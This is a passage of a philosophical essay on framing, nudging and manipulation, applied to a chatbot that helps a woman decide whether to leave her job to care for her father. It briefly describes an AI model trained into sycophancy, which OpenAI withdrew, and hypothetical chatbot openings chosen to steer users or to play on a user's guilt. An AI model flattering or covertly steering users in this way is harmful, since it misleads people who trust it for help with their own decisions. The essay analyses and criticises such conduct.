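Even if a designer may choose a framing for the outcome it produces, that doesn't establish that the outcome should be the one that is best for the person making the decision. The philosopher Jamie Kelly accepts that planners can't avoid influencing people, but argues in *Libertarian paternalism, utilitarianism, and justice* that evidence on framing shows only which wording leads to which choices. To rank the wordings, a planner needs a moral standard, and the evidence supports several equally well.

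In Kelly's version of the cafeteria example, the director can put either sea bass with salad or an egg salad sandwich at the front of the line. She believes that the fish is healthier for her customers, but that flying it in from Chile is bad for the environment. She will promote the fish if she cares only about her customers, but the egg salad if she cares about everyone's welfare and the environmental harm is large enough. Both choices are well-meaning and leave customers free to take the other dish.

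In another example, a legislator drafts a referendum on property taxes. She can propose to "raise taxes by 2 percent over last year" or to keep the same 2 percent rate of increase as in previous years. People tend to prefer the status quo, so the proposal will probably get more votes if it sounds like a continuation. The legislator believes lower taxes would be better for the voters, but higher taxes would help the worst-off citizens, who tend not to vote. A paternalist would present the increase as a change, while a follower of John Rawls, whose theory of justice gives special weight to the worst off, would present it as a continuation.

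Kelly notes that Sunstein and Thaler themselves praise nudges that mostly benefit other people. Making organ donation the default helps patients who need organs, and etching a fly into airport urinals helps the cleaners because men aim better.

Kelly also considers the reply that people who have power over others have a duty to use it for those people's benefit. He answers that this duty would need its own moral defence, since a utilitarian would want the power used for everyone's benefit and a Rawlsian would want it used for justice. This is a strong objection to the inevitability argument as a guide for governments, which have to consider everyone, but it is weaker against a reflection aid. The woman opened the chat for help with her own decision, and a designer who secretly framed it for the taxpayer's benefit would be abusing her trust. But this reason for putting her first comes from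 what she asked the tool to do, not from framing being unavoidable.

Even a designer who puts the user first has to decide what is good for her. Sunstein and Thaler's libertarian paternalism, which steers people toward their own good while leaving their options open, requires the same decision. Till Grüne-Yanoff objects in *Old wine in new casks* (2012) that its defenders' ideas of welfare respect neither the subjectivity nor the plurality of people's values. A designer who counts a secure pension as the woman's good and ignores what time with her father means to her would be open to this criticism. The designer could instead write the opening that is easiest to understand, without aiming at any result for the woman.

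### Best by the chooser's own judgment

Thaler and Sunstein answer the charge that planners impose their own values by saying that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Director similarly defines a patient's good as whatever treatment best achieves what the patient wants. Both standards work well when a person has a settled aim. If a patient wants to live and surgery is clearly her best chance, the doctor knows that surgery is good for her.

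But the evidence that makes framing seem important also suggests that people often have no settled aim. Daniel Hausman, who had earlier criticised nudges with Welch, explains in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022) that behavioural economists have found that people often construct their preferences while they are choosing. An employee who has never thought about retirement may come to prefer saving because her employer automatically enrolled her in a retirement plan. If her employer hadn't, she might have come to prefer spending the money now. In either case, she might later say that she was better off, so her employer can't use her judgment to decide which way to nudge her.

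One response is to suppose that a person has a true preference, free of the influence of defaults and wording, and that a good nudge brings it out. Hausman agrees with several critics that this is hard to reconcile with the research. If people make up many of their preferences on the spot, an economist who claims to uncover the true one may be inventing it. *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture* raises the related problem that people's surroundings shape the preferences they adopt as well as the choices they make.

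Lichtenberg would put less weight on finding a single preference. She thinks most people have conflicting desires, such as wanting cake and wanting to live to a healthy old age, so nudging them toward the healthier food serves something they want. But nudging them toward the cake would also serve something they want. Conflicting desires weaken the complaint that a nudge goes against someone's will, but they make it harder to say which nudge is in that person's interest.

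According to Hausman, Sunstein replies that the goal is welfare and that people's own judgments are usually a good test of it. Hausman agrees but thinks this gives up the original promise to leave values to the chooser. He would still allow nudges based on rules of thumb about what is good for most people. For example, fruit is healthier than chocolate mousse, health is good, and mousse has no other important advantage. A cafeteria owner who knows this may put the fruit in front, since anyone who wants mousse can still take it. The owner doesn't need to know what any particular customer truly prefers.

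This is a sensible defence of nudging people toward fruit. It relies on rules that almost nobody disputes and on people being able to easily choose something else. Hausman also admits that it assumes the person doing the nudging has the authority to promote people's welfare, which someone could contest.

### The job and the parent

The designer of a chatbot for people thinking of leaving their jobs might try to use the inevitability argument, because the chatbot has to open the conversation somehow. She has found in tests that more users stay in their jobs if it begins with salary and pension, so she asks which opening is better for users.

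The test results don't show which choice the designer should encourage. Staying may be better for the woman's finances, and leaving may be better for her father. Her employer would probably want her to stay, while a government that would otherwise have to pay for his care might want her to leave. Either could use the same results to choose an opening that served its interests. Even if the designer considers only the woman, two reasonable rules of thumb conflict. People shouldn't lightly give up a pension, and they shouldn't miss the last good years with a parent. Neither rule clearly outweighs the other in the way that health outweighs mousse in Hausman's example.

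The woman's own judgment doesn't settle it either. In ten years she may be glad of the pension if she stays, or of the afternoons if she leaves, and she opened the chat because she doesn't yet know which matters more to her. A mistake could also be hard to undo, because she may not get her job back, whereas a customer who took the fruit can have cake tomorrow.

The designer is therefore free to choose some opening, and nobody can fairly complain just because it has an effect. She may choose the one users find clearest, or one that mentions both the father and the pension. This doesn't permit her to choose the pension opening to keep people in their jobs. She would need to know that staying is better for them and have some standing to act on that knowledge. Director's doctor has both, because the patient wants to live and has come to someone whose job is to help her live. A reflection aid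 is only meant to help people think, so its designer should prefer the opening that helps the woman think more clearly, whichever way she then decides, if the two are otherwise equal.

Some steering would still be acceptable. Suppose she writes late at night, after an argument with her manager, that she is about to resign by email. The chatbot might suggest that she sleep on it and find out about unpaid leave first, and its designer may well have written that suggestion to stop people from resigning in anger. Hausman and Welch themselves have little objection to cooling-off periods, because these counteract haste without pushing people toward one option. Following the suggestion keeps her in the job overnight, but she can resign just as easily in the morning. It is good advice because people who resign in anger often regret it, and it would be just as good if the chatbot could present everything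 else neutrally. The fact that influence is unavoidable can at most remove an objection to steering, so steering still needs a separate justification.

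## Does foreseeing the effect make inaction a choice?

The original inevitability argument relies on every arrangement having some effect, whether or not anyone knows what it is. Ivanković and Moles reject that version but defend a narrower one that depends on what the designer knows. If she can reliably predict what people will do under every arrangement open to her, including the one already in place, she controls the outcome whichever she picks, so leaving things alone is also a choice.

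### Carolyn, Naïve Bill and James

Ivanković and Moles develop the argument through three cafeteria managers. One of them, Carolyn, is an expert who can predict the effect of each layout. A customer recognizes her layout from a magazine article about promoting healthy eating and complains that she is manipulating him. Carolyn replies that she had to pick some layout and had a fairly good idea how each would affect her customers. She therefore could not avoid knowingly influencing him.

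Naïve Bill has spent a week at "Heuristics School" and knows the effect of only one layout. If he uses it, the customer has a fair complaint, because Bill could have picked a layout whose effect he didn't know. Both managers control where the food goes, but to control the effect on customers, they must also be able to predict it. Bill can avoid that kind of control by picking another layout, but Carolyn can't, because she can predict the effect of every layout.

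Later in the story, the customer organizes a protest and Carolyn loses her job. The remaining staff, who know nothing about behaviour, happen to set up nearly the same layout. James, who is as expert as Carolyn, then takes over, sees what effect the layout will have, and happily leaves it in place. Ivanković and Moles think the customer has exactly as much reason to complain about James as about Carolyn, even though she arranged the food and he did nothing.

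The argument doesn't require perfect knowledge. Carolyn may make occasional mistakes, and she needn't be able to quantify her predictions. A designer with few options doesn't have to be an expert either. Ivanković and Moles imagine a prison warden who has only two colours of paint for the walls, a green that calms inmates and a red that makes them more aggressive. If he knows this, he can't avoid choosing between the two effects, even by leaving the walls red.

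### What the revised argument permits

The argument removes the presumption in favour of leaving things alone. Suppose nobody designed cafeteria A with behaviour in mind, while cafeteria B promotes healthy food that customers would otherwise overlook. An expert who can predict the effects of both has no reason to prefer A just because nobody planned its effects.

She has no reason yet to prefer B either. The argument doesn't establish whether she should promote health, profit or anything else. Customers can still object to what she promotes, but according to Ivanković and Moles, they can't object that she arranged the food with the effects of its placement in mind.

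The philosopher Kalle Grill (2014) similarly argues in *Expanding the Nudge* that if people can change an artificial setting without giving anything up, they have to justify leaving it alone as much as changing it. Grill concedes that designers can often avoid intentional nudging, for example by planning a park only for beauty and cost. But he sees nothing inherently wrong with intending to influence people. In his view, nobody has reason to complain if someone picks one of two warning signs for a power station because it makes people more careful.

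The revised argument also fills a gap in Director's defence of framing, which assumed that all the options share the same fault. Carolyn's options are equally at fault if the fault is controlling what people do, but she can still avoid the fault if it is steering. The argument therefore depends on whether intending an effect is morally different from merely foreseeing it.

### Does knowledge force intention?

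Ivanković and Moles quote the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who wrote in 2021 that once we know from behavioural science how choices are affected, "intentionality is forced, in a sense". A designer who knows this and has to choose some design can hardly say that she didn't know what effect it would have.

But a designer can foresee an effect without intending it. A dentist knows that drilling will hurt, but would gladly use a painless drill. Similarly, the two designers who adopted the same pension opening both foresaw that it would keep people in their jobs, but only the first intended this. The second chose the opening for its clarity. If new tests showed that it made people resign, the first designer would drop it, while the second could keep it because it was still clear.

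James is harder to classify because he may be leaving the layout alone in order to get its effect. His case is good evidence that acting and omitting can be morally alike, but it doesn't show that intending an effect and merely foreseeing it are morally alike.

To support the claim that foreseen effects can count as intended, Ivanković and Moles cite experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, in which people often judged a harm that someone had merely foreseen as though it were intended. They add in a footnote that people don't usually judge foreseen benefits this way. The experiments are therefore weak support, since nudges are supposed to be beneficial. If foresight alone made an effect count as intended, people should judge benefits and harms alike.

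A better example is a cafeteria manager who gives a prominent place to food with added iron. This would benefit most customers but could seriously harm those with hemochromatosis, a rare condition in which iron builds up in the body. She would be responsible for that harm even if she didn't intend it, and even if someone else had put the food there and she had only left it. This is convincing, but it shows only that a designer can be at fault for leaving things alone. Changing them in order to influence people might still be wrong. Ivanković and Moles take no position on how far reliable prediction reduces the importance of intention. They think reliable prediction doesn't affect what is permissible in cases like Carolyn's, and that anyone who disagrees should show why.

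Pedersen's *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* (2022) argues that because designers contribute to people's choices whatever they do, they may consider which choices they are contributing to. Pedersen holds that whether to contribute is often within the designer's own "legitimate sphere of control", so the designer isn't substituting their judgment for other people's. Similarly, a man can refuse to drive a friend to a casino because the car is his, and still let the friend decide whether to gamble.

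This defence is more convincing for a cafeteria owner who would rather sell less cake than for a reflection aid. If the friend asks the man for help deciding whether to go to the casino, and the man words every question to keep his friend at home, he is no longer just deciding what to do with his own car.

### What a helpful nudge takes away

In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2024), the philosopher David Enoch tries to explain what is wrong with even a helpful nudge. He distinguishes two values within autonomy: sovereignty, which is having the final say over what one does, and non-alienation, which is living in line with one's deep commitments. A committed dieter who gives in and eats dessert has sovereignty but acts against his commitments. If his son takes the dessert away, the dieter keeps to his diet but loses the final say.

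A nudge can leave both values intact. In Enoch's main example, a cafeteria owner places bacon away from eye level to help a man who keeps kosher but is sometimes tempted by it. The man can still take the bacon, and he stays true to his commitments by leaving it. But Enoch thinks full autonomy also requires a link between the two values. If the man resists the bacon unaided, he keeps kosher because the decision was his. That link is missing if he leaves the bacon because of where the owner put it. Enoch compares him to a skilled archer who hits the target by luck rather than through skill.

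Enoch's "because" is about explanation. Every choice has countless causes, including the temperature of the room, and he asks which of them belong in a good answer to "Why did he not choose the bacon?" He agrees with Sunstein that the bacon has no natural place in a cafeteria. But if the owner moved it to stop the man from choosing it, an answer that leaves this out is inadequate. If the owner put it in the same place for an unrelated reason, its position usually isn't worth mentioning. So Enoch can hold that intention matters even though there is no neutral arrangement to compare with.

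He also treats the loss of autonomy as a matter of degree. If almost everyone stays with a default pension plan, the default explains nearly all of an employee's saving and her own decision explains very little. If the default has only a weak effect, her decision explains more, and she loses less autonomy.

It isn't obvious, though, why the owner's purpose should make the bacon's position a better explanation. If bacon sales fell because the owner moved it, the new position explains the drop whatever the owner had in mind. Enoch admits that what counts as a good explanation depends on context, and that an unplanned arrangement can also reduce autonomy, though usually by less. He also allows for nudges that social structures produce without anyone intending them. These concessions weaken the distinction between intending an effect and foreseeing it.

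The theory also seems to imply that the owner could help the man become more autonomous by putting the bacon in front of him. Enoch replies that people often shouldn't aim at autonomy directly, and that other reasons may outweigh it. This is reasonable, but it means the loss he has identified can be small enough to accept. Many people who keep kosher would probably be glad of help avoiding bacon.

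### Where the two accounts disagree

Suppose the designer of the job chatbot knows how every available opening affects users. Applied to her, the two accounts give roughly these results:

| What the designer does | Ivanković and Moles | Enoch |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the pension opening to keep people in their jobs | Users may object to her goal, but not to her shaping their choices | The opening reduces autonomy |
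| Writes it because it is clearest, knowing its effect | She must still answer for the effect | It probably reduces autonomy less |
| Leaves an opening that nobody planned, because it keeps people in their jobs | The same as if she had written it | It probably reduces autonomy, since her purpose explains why it is still there |

The accounts largely agree about acting and omitting. If the designer knows that an unplanned opening keeps people in their jobs and leaves it in place for that reason, she can't excuse herself by pointing out that she never wrote it. They disagree about whether intention matters. Ivanković and Moles haven't shown that it doesn't, and Enoch's explanation of why it does relies on an unclear idea of what makes an explanation good.

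Enoch's remarks about relationships offer a stronger basis for objecting to steering. He thinks a nudge is wrong when it violates a kind of respect that the people involved owe each other, unless something outweighs that wrong. He imagines someone who brings up holiday plans only after a good dinner, knowing that their partner gives in more easily then. Enoch thinks partners generally owe each other more than this, though they needn't avoid smiling when they raise the subject. Unlike a cafeteria, a company that offers a tool for thinking through a decision has arguably taken on a similar duty, at least for that decision.

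### Is an AI developer a Carolyn or a Bill?

An AI developer who compares two openings in a randomized experiment learns about both at once, so she is in Carolyn's position when she chooses between them. But she could also write thousands of other openings, and she doesn't know what effects those would have.

Ivanković and Moles discuss such a person, Bridget, who can predict the effects of several of the available arrangements but not all of them. They say she falls short of the threshold for inevitability because she can still pick an arrangement whose effect she doesn't know. A developer who has tested five openings is in the same position, so strictly speaking the revised argument doesn't apply to her. They add that the objection to using this knowledge is weaker for Bridget than for Bill, because she can use it for more worthwhile purposes.

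Under this threshold, Bill could answer the customer's complaint by returning to Heuristics School, learning what the other layouts do, and then putting up the same layout for the same reason. The customer seems to have no less reason to mind it. Similarly, a developer who wanted to keep people in their jobs could improve her defence just by running more tests. Ivanković and Moles can reply that Bill had the option of choosing blindly and gave it up by learning more. That is true, but if his purpose was the problem, learning more doesn't solve it.

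Unlike a wilderness, a chatbot also has no untouched arrangement. If the developer deletes her instructions about how to begin, the model will still produce an opening based on its training. Perhaps nobody planned that opening, just as nobody planned the layout James found, but once the developer has measured its effect, keeping it is a choice.

She may not need an experiment to foresee a large effect. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the plans of economic studies, most of them randomized trials, and asked them to predict results that became public only after the models' training data ended. The most accurate model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts of results in 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, and its average squared error was about half that of always predicting no effect. The models were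 also fairly good at identifying which effects were hard to predict.

When people are evenly split on a yes-or-no decision, an error of 0.053 standard deviations is between two and three percentage points. The average nudge probably has a smaller effect than that, so the developer often couldn't use a forecast to tell which of two ordinary openings keeps more people in their jobs. She might still be able to spot an opening with an unusually large effect. However, Vivalt studied economic programmes, and forecasts about a chatbot's wording could be less accurate.

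### Is it negligent not to measure?

If knowing the effects makes a developer responsible for them, she might prefer not to find out. But deciding not to look is also a choice, and it is hard to defend when finding out takes little effort and the decisions are important. Grill argues that once a designer learns that findings about behaviour exist, she must either use them or actively avoid using them. Bill can't be blamed for failing to predict what he had no way of knowing, but a company that already runs experiments on millions of users doesn't have that excuse.

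In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI later explained that its pre-release tests had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But it had no specific evaluation for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Not measuring a known risk looks more like negligence than innocent ignorance, even if the problem is easier to see in hindsight.

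A small clinic with its own reflection aid has too few users to detect an effect as small as the average nudge's, so nobody could fairly blame it for not knowing about one. It could still read some of the conversations to see whether the chatbot keeps mentioning the pension and never the father.

Measuring the effect also doesn't commit a developer to steering. Suppose she finds that 8 more users in 100 stay in their jobs with one opening than with another. The experiment measures only the difference between the openings, so she can't tell from it which one is influencing people. But she now knows that the choice of opening matters, so she can look for the reason and write one that leaves out less.

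### What a group result says about one user

Carolyn can predict what her customers will do as a group, but not what the customer who complained will have for lunch. Ivanković and Moles compare her to casino designers, who can arrange for most gamblers to lose money without knowing whether a particular person will pull a slot machine's lever.

The same is true of tests on a chatbot. Suppose 52 in every 100 users stay in their jobs after the pension opening and 50 after the opening about the father. The pension opening may have kept two people who would otherwise have left, or it may have kept ten and led eight others to resign. The developer can predict the total either way, but she doesn't know whether the opening will change the decision of the woman with the ailing father. It would be misleading to say that the developer controls that decision.

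The result also doesn't show that the two extra people who stay would have regretted leaving. OpenAI acknowledged a related problem after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference".

In a footnote, Enoch discusses the gap between group and individual. Someone who leaves the bacon may be unable to know whether he would have resisted it at eye level, and this may deprive him of an achievement he could know was his own. Likewise, if the woman stays in her job and later reads the test results, she can't tell whether she stayed because of the opening.

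But Enoch's claim that the loss grows with the measured effect fits a group better than a single person. If the opening changed the decisions of two users in 100, it explains much of what those two did and perhaps very little of what the other 98 did. The average effect can help a developer compare openings, but it may hide a serious loss for a few people, some of whom can't reverse their decision.

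AI systems may also become better than Carolyn at predicting what one person will do. Ivanković and Moles say that she would have to know a customer's tastes and values intimately to predict his lunch. The woman tells a reflection aid this kind of thing, including how she feels about her father and how much she worries about money. A developer who tested openings on many people with similar worries might come much closer to predicting her decision. Ivanković and Moles's argument implies that this would make the developer more like Carolyn and so strengthen the developer's defence, although the developer would still have to justify the direction chosen. Enoch's argument implies that the woman would lose more autonomy if the developer used the prediction to steer her. Enoch's answer is more plausible here, because the woman told the chatbot about her worries to get help with thinking, and she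 would have good reason to object if its developer used them to find the words most likely to keep her in her job.

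## When does framing become manipulation?

Many people would call it manipulation if a developer used what the woman had confided to find the words most likely to keep her in her job, but few would if the model had produced the same words by chance. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes the two cases, and on some theories of manipulation, either both are manipulation or neither is.

### The bypassing account

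On the bypassing account, an influence is manipulative when it bypasses a person's capacity to weigh reasons. Subliminal messages like the one Hausman and Welch imagined would be the clearest case. Equivalence frames seem to work in a similar way. Hanna's patient accepts surgery when it is described as having a 90% survival rate but would refuse it if it were described as having a 10% death rate, though she hasn't weighed different reasons in the two cases. With emphasis frames, only the choice of what to emphasize bypasses deliberation. The woman with the ailing father can think carefully about her pension once the AI has mentioned it, but she never considered whether it should come first.

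But every presentation works partly this way, since some figure or consideration has to come first. If that is enough to make a presentation manipulative, then all of them are, including those nobody planned, and a designer can't use the word to choose between two openings.

Adjusting the meaning of "bypass" doesn't solve the problem, as Noggle explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If manipulation has to bypass deliberation completely, then guilt trips and peer pressure aren't manipulative, because people do think about them. Neither is the pension opening, whatever its purpose. If any non-rational influence counts, then it is manipulative to dress up for a job interview, or to show drivers a graphic picture of a crash that tells them nothing new. The picture would appeal to reason if emotions were part of reasoning, but anyone who defends the account this way has to say which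 emotional appeals are acceptable, and that is close to what the account was supposed to explain.

### What else might be needed

A further condition might be concealment. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Framing fits this definition well, since few patients notice which figure the doctor chose. But nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss, and most people still call them manipulative.

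Hidden influence can also seem innocent. In *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, Director imagines a salesman who says 90% of his couches last over five years, because he knows the customer is less likely to buy if he says 10% don't. Director thinks the salesman has no duty to reveal this. That is plausible for couches, since the customer already knows the salesman wants to sell one, but the woman has no reason to expect that a tool for thinking through her decision was built to favour one answer.

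Perhaps, then, manipulation requires a hidden aim. Radim Belohrad, whom Noggle quotes, holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. This would include a designer who offers help with thinking while secretly steering the user, but not a teenager who nags for a new phone, since everyone knows what he wants.

Other philosophers think manipulation requires an intention, whether hidden or not. Intention matters to Enoch, and Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least some types of it, is the intentional use of non-rational influence that makes a person's deliberation worse. An opening that nobody planned wouldn't be manipulation of this kind. But a husband who sulks until he gets his way may be manipulative without ever planning to be. The condition is even harder to apply to AI systems, because their wording often comes from training whose effects nobody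 intended, such as the flattery OpenAI unintentionally trained into GPT-4o.

Another possibility is that manipulation has to be hard to resist. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer 2023) builds on the work of Yashar Saghai, who requires that a nudge be easy to resist. Most framing effects are small, so most frames would probably not count as manipulation by this standard. But people can't easily resist an influence they don't notice, and an attempt to manipulate someone isn't excused because the influence is weak. If the woman sees through her brother's guilt trip and ignores it, he has still tried to manipulate her.

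Finally, Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulation works either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This condition is useful when an AI knows the user well. The woman has written that she feels selfish for wanting to keep her job, and an AI that kept returning to the word "selfish" to make her resign would be playing on that feeling. Whether the condition covers ordinary framing depends on whether responding to wording at all is a weakness.

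### Trickery and pressure

Some philosophers explain manipulation as trickery rather than as bypassing reason. In 1996, Noggle argued that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards, as Iago does when he fills Othello with false suspicions.

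Emphasis frames fall under the standard for attention. Suppose the designer thinks that time with a dying parent matters more than a pension, but opens with the pension because her company wants people to keep working. She is tricking users, because she is trying to direct their attention to what she regards as the less important consideration. If she thinks the pension matters more, she isn't tricking them, even though the words and their effect are the same.

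That result is uncomfortable because it excuses anyone sufficiently convinced of their own advice. Hanna would instead ask whether the person's state of mind really is faulty, whatever the influencer believes. This test works for a patient who overestimates the danger of an operation, but not for the woman, because nobody can say how much attention her pension deserves.

Director thinks a doctor who uses the survival rate isn't tricking a patient who wants to live, because the patient correctly comes to believe that the surgery is right for her. But he takes trickery to mean causing a false belief, which is narrower than Noggle's definition. Massimo Renzo, whom Noggle discusses, counts it as manipulation to intentionally lead someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason. By that standard, it matters whether the patient chose surgery because of her odds or because "survival" sounded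 better.

On the pressure account, manipulation lies between persuasion and coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. A single framed question doesn't put this kind of pressure on someone, but a long conversation might. The career program that Nepal and colleagues studied, for example, almost always asked again when people declined to choose. If an AI asks the woman for the fourth time what she would find hardest to lose, it is close to nagging her.

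Most philosophers who write about pressure regard it as one form of manipulation among several. Noggle has recently tried to unite pressure with trickery by arguing that both work through a mistake. Someone who gives in to pressure acts against their own better judgement, while someone who falls for a trick acquires a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will cover every case. In a 2025 book that Noggle describes, Cohen treats manipulation as a matter of degree that depends on several features, including how far an influence departs from what people expect in the situation. This difference in expectations helps explain why the couch salesman seems less manipulative than a reflection aid that uses the same technique.

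### Manipulation as carelessness

The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks all of this puts too much weight on what manipulators want to do to people. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he argues that manipulators share a failure to care whether their method of influence reveals reasons to the other person. A method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to do what they have reason to do, because they recognize those reasons.

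Klenk gives two tests, and an influence is manipulative if it fails either:

1. If the method had not revealed reasons, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
2. If the influencer uses the method, it does reveal reasons.

A school cafeteria manager who puts the salad in front fails the first test. He wants the students to eat salad, not to have false beliefs or poor standards, but he would put it there whether or not that helped them see why they should eat it. A politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment also fails if she doesn't care about the environment and would have used a catchy song if that had won more votes. Klenk compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

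Klenk's account fits AI companies well. Suppose a company lets software choose whichever opening keeps people chatting longest. Nobody there has a view about pensions or fathers, and nobody wants users to reason badly, so trickery or an intention to steer would be hard to prove. But on Klenk's account, the company is still manipulating users if nobody cares whether the chosen opening helps them see their reasons.

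The tests need some repair. Read literally, the second would make an honest doctor manipulative if a careful explanation only confused the patient, although Klenk says elsewhere that people who care about the process aren't manipulative. The first doesn't fully cover emphasis frames. The pension opening reveals a reason, since the pension is real and matters to the woman. A designer could therefore pass the first test and still steer, by considering only openings that reveal reasons and then picking the one that keeps the most people in their jobs.

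Klenk also describes manipulators as people who don't care whether their method helps someone assess their situation adequately. This wording deals with the gap, because a designer who deliberately shows the woman half of her situation isn't trying to help her assess it. Under this standard, designers should also choose a reflection aid's openings based on how well users understand their decision afterwards.

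### Sunstein's definition

In the mid-2010s, Sunstein called an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This is a version of the bypassing account with a threshold, so whether an influence counts as manipulative depends largely on how much engagement is sufficient.

His 2025 book *Manipulation* shifts the emphasis from engagement to respect. *Defining Manipulation* (2025), which shares its title with the book's first chapter, describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". The difference matters for things like alarm clocks and pill reminders, which engage hardly any deliberation but needn't disrespect it.

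Trickery has also become more prominent in Sunstein's account of manipulation. The book's preface calls manipulation "often (not always) a kind of trickery" and admits that no definition captures all of it. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he drops the qualification and calls it "a form of trickery that fails to treat people with respect". As an example, he jokes that he worked on his own book for 15 years and that if people don't find it convincing, he will be too sad to cope, with two children and two dogs to look after. This guilt trip would be just as manipulative if every word were true, so the preface's broader definition fits it better. A remark in an interview probably doesn't mean that he has given up that definition.

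Sunstein wants to define manipulation before deciding whether it is wrong, because a doctor might be right to manipulate a patient for the sake of her health. One case he uses to test readers' intuitions is a real estate company that presents information so that tenants focus on the monthly rent and overlook the high costs of electricity, water and repairs. This is an emphasis frame, and the pension opening resembles it. The main difference is that any tenant would want to know about the repairs, and once she knows, she can add their cost to the rent. The woman can't add up a pension and an afternoon with her father, so it is harder to say that either opening has misled her.

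Sunstein argues that most nudges are not manipulative but that some are. He thinks a convincing objection is less likely when a nudge has a legitimate aim and is fully transparent and open to public scrutiny. The pension opening would not be fully transparent if the designer kept her purpose to herself.

### Do frames bypass reason at all?

The philosopher Neil Levy rejects the assumption, made in most of the accounts so far, that responding to a frame falls short of reasoning. He argues in The Philosophers' Magazine that fast, automatic responses also come from reasoning mechanisms, because the function of these mechanisms is to respond appropriately to information. People who stick with a default often take it as a recommendation, and following a recommendation is usually sensible. A well-designed nudge therefore gives people a reason in a form that these mechanisms can process.

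Levy discusses a study in which 54% of lung specialists ordered a scan for a patient when the decision was left to them. When they read that a colleague had already ordered the scan, 71% let the order stand. The researchers took this for an irrational bias towards leaving things as they were. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs.

He still considers some nudges unacceptable. Like arguments, nudges can mislead, and both are disrespectful when someone designs them to do so. In his view, the fault is giving bad reasons, whichever part of the mind receives them.

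Parmer is sympathetic to Levy's view but objects that a cigarette advertisement can make it salient that attractive people smoke, which is no reason to smoke. Levy has to say that the mechanism misfires in such cases, but Parmer thinks Levy hasn't described the mechanisms well enough to tell when they misfire.

The other problem would remain even if Levy were right about them. Parmer describes nudges as working through rules of thumb, such as taking the first dish that is good enough. These are often good rules, and people can drop them when they notice a better way to decide. But a designer who knows which rule people will follow can arrange things so that sensible reasoning leads them to the choice the designer wants. The woman might reason well from an opening that someone chose to keep her at work, but the designer would deserve no credit for her reasoning.

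### What a choice of words reveals

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie have given Levy's idea some experimental support. They started from an earlier experiment by McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson, in which people were more likely to call a glass of water "half empty" if it had been full before than if it had been empty. "Half full" and "half empty" describe the same amount of water, but listeners could guess from the speaker's choice of words whether the glass had started full or empty.

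*Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) distinguishes logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two frames are information equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. Many logically equivalent frames are not information equivalent. A surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive, rather than that 10% die, may be hinting that this is a good rate for such an operation, or that she would have the operation herself. A patient who takes the hint isn't necessarily being irrational.

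People might draw these inferences and still be swayed by the sound of the words, so drawing them doesn't show that they cause framing effects. Two experiments in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (2017) suggest that the inferences are enough to produce a framing effect, and that blocking them may remove it. In an example from Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), labelling ground beef "75% lean" suggests that beef is usually less lean, while "25% fat" suggests that it is usually less fatty, so a shopper who prefers the first package may be responding to a sensible guess about other packages. They say that such implied meanings can explain several classic framing effects, which leaves open whether others work differently.

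This research implies that if users treat a designer's wording as a hint, she is giving them information whether she means to or not, and that information may be false.

### When the speaker is an AI

The glass experiment depended on speakers knowing how full the glass had been before. A language model learned to write from human text, so it may well have picked up the same habits with words like "half empty" and "lean". When it knows the relevant facts, a reader might learn something from its choice of words.

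The woman is likely to infer more than that. If the AI responds to her message by asking about her pension, she may suppose that it has considered her situation and found the pension especially important. That could be true, in which case her inference is reasonable. But the question could also come from an instruction the company wrote, from training that rewarded answers users liked, or from the randomness in how models generate text. She can usually learn something about what a friend thinks from the friend's first question, but the AI may ask everybody the same one.

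She could partly check this by starting the conversation several times. If half the openings are about her father, she learned very little from the one she got first. If all of them are about the pension, she could say in a new conversation that the pension is tiny and see whether the AI still begins with it. If it does, the opening isn't a judgement about her case. Few people will go to this trouble, but a developer could easily do it for them and publish the results.

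The inference also depends on trust. In a later experiment with speakers and listeners whose interests conflicted, speakers no longer chose frames consistently, and listeners no longer drew different conclusions from different frames. This suggests that people can sensibly discount a frame, but only if they know that the interests conflict. The woman cannot see that the company wants her to stay in her job, and people often describe even flattering chatbots as objective.

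Her inference is most accurate when somebody is steering her. If a designer chose the opening to keep people at work, somebody is recommending that she stay, whereas nobody is recommending anything if it came about by chance. But she would take the designer's recommendation for advice from something that had read about her father, when the designer chose it before she had written a word. Levy's defence works much better for the suggestion that she wait until morning before resigning in anger, which is plainly advice and has a good reason behind it that she can recognize for herself.

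### Four versions of the same opening

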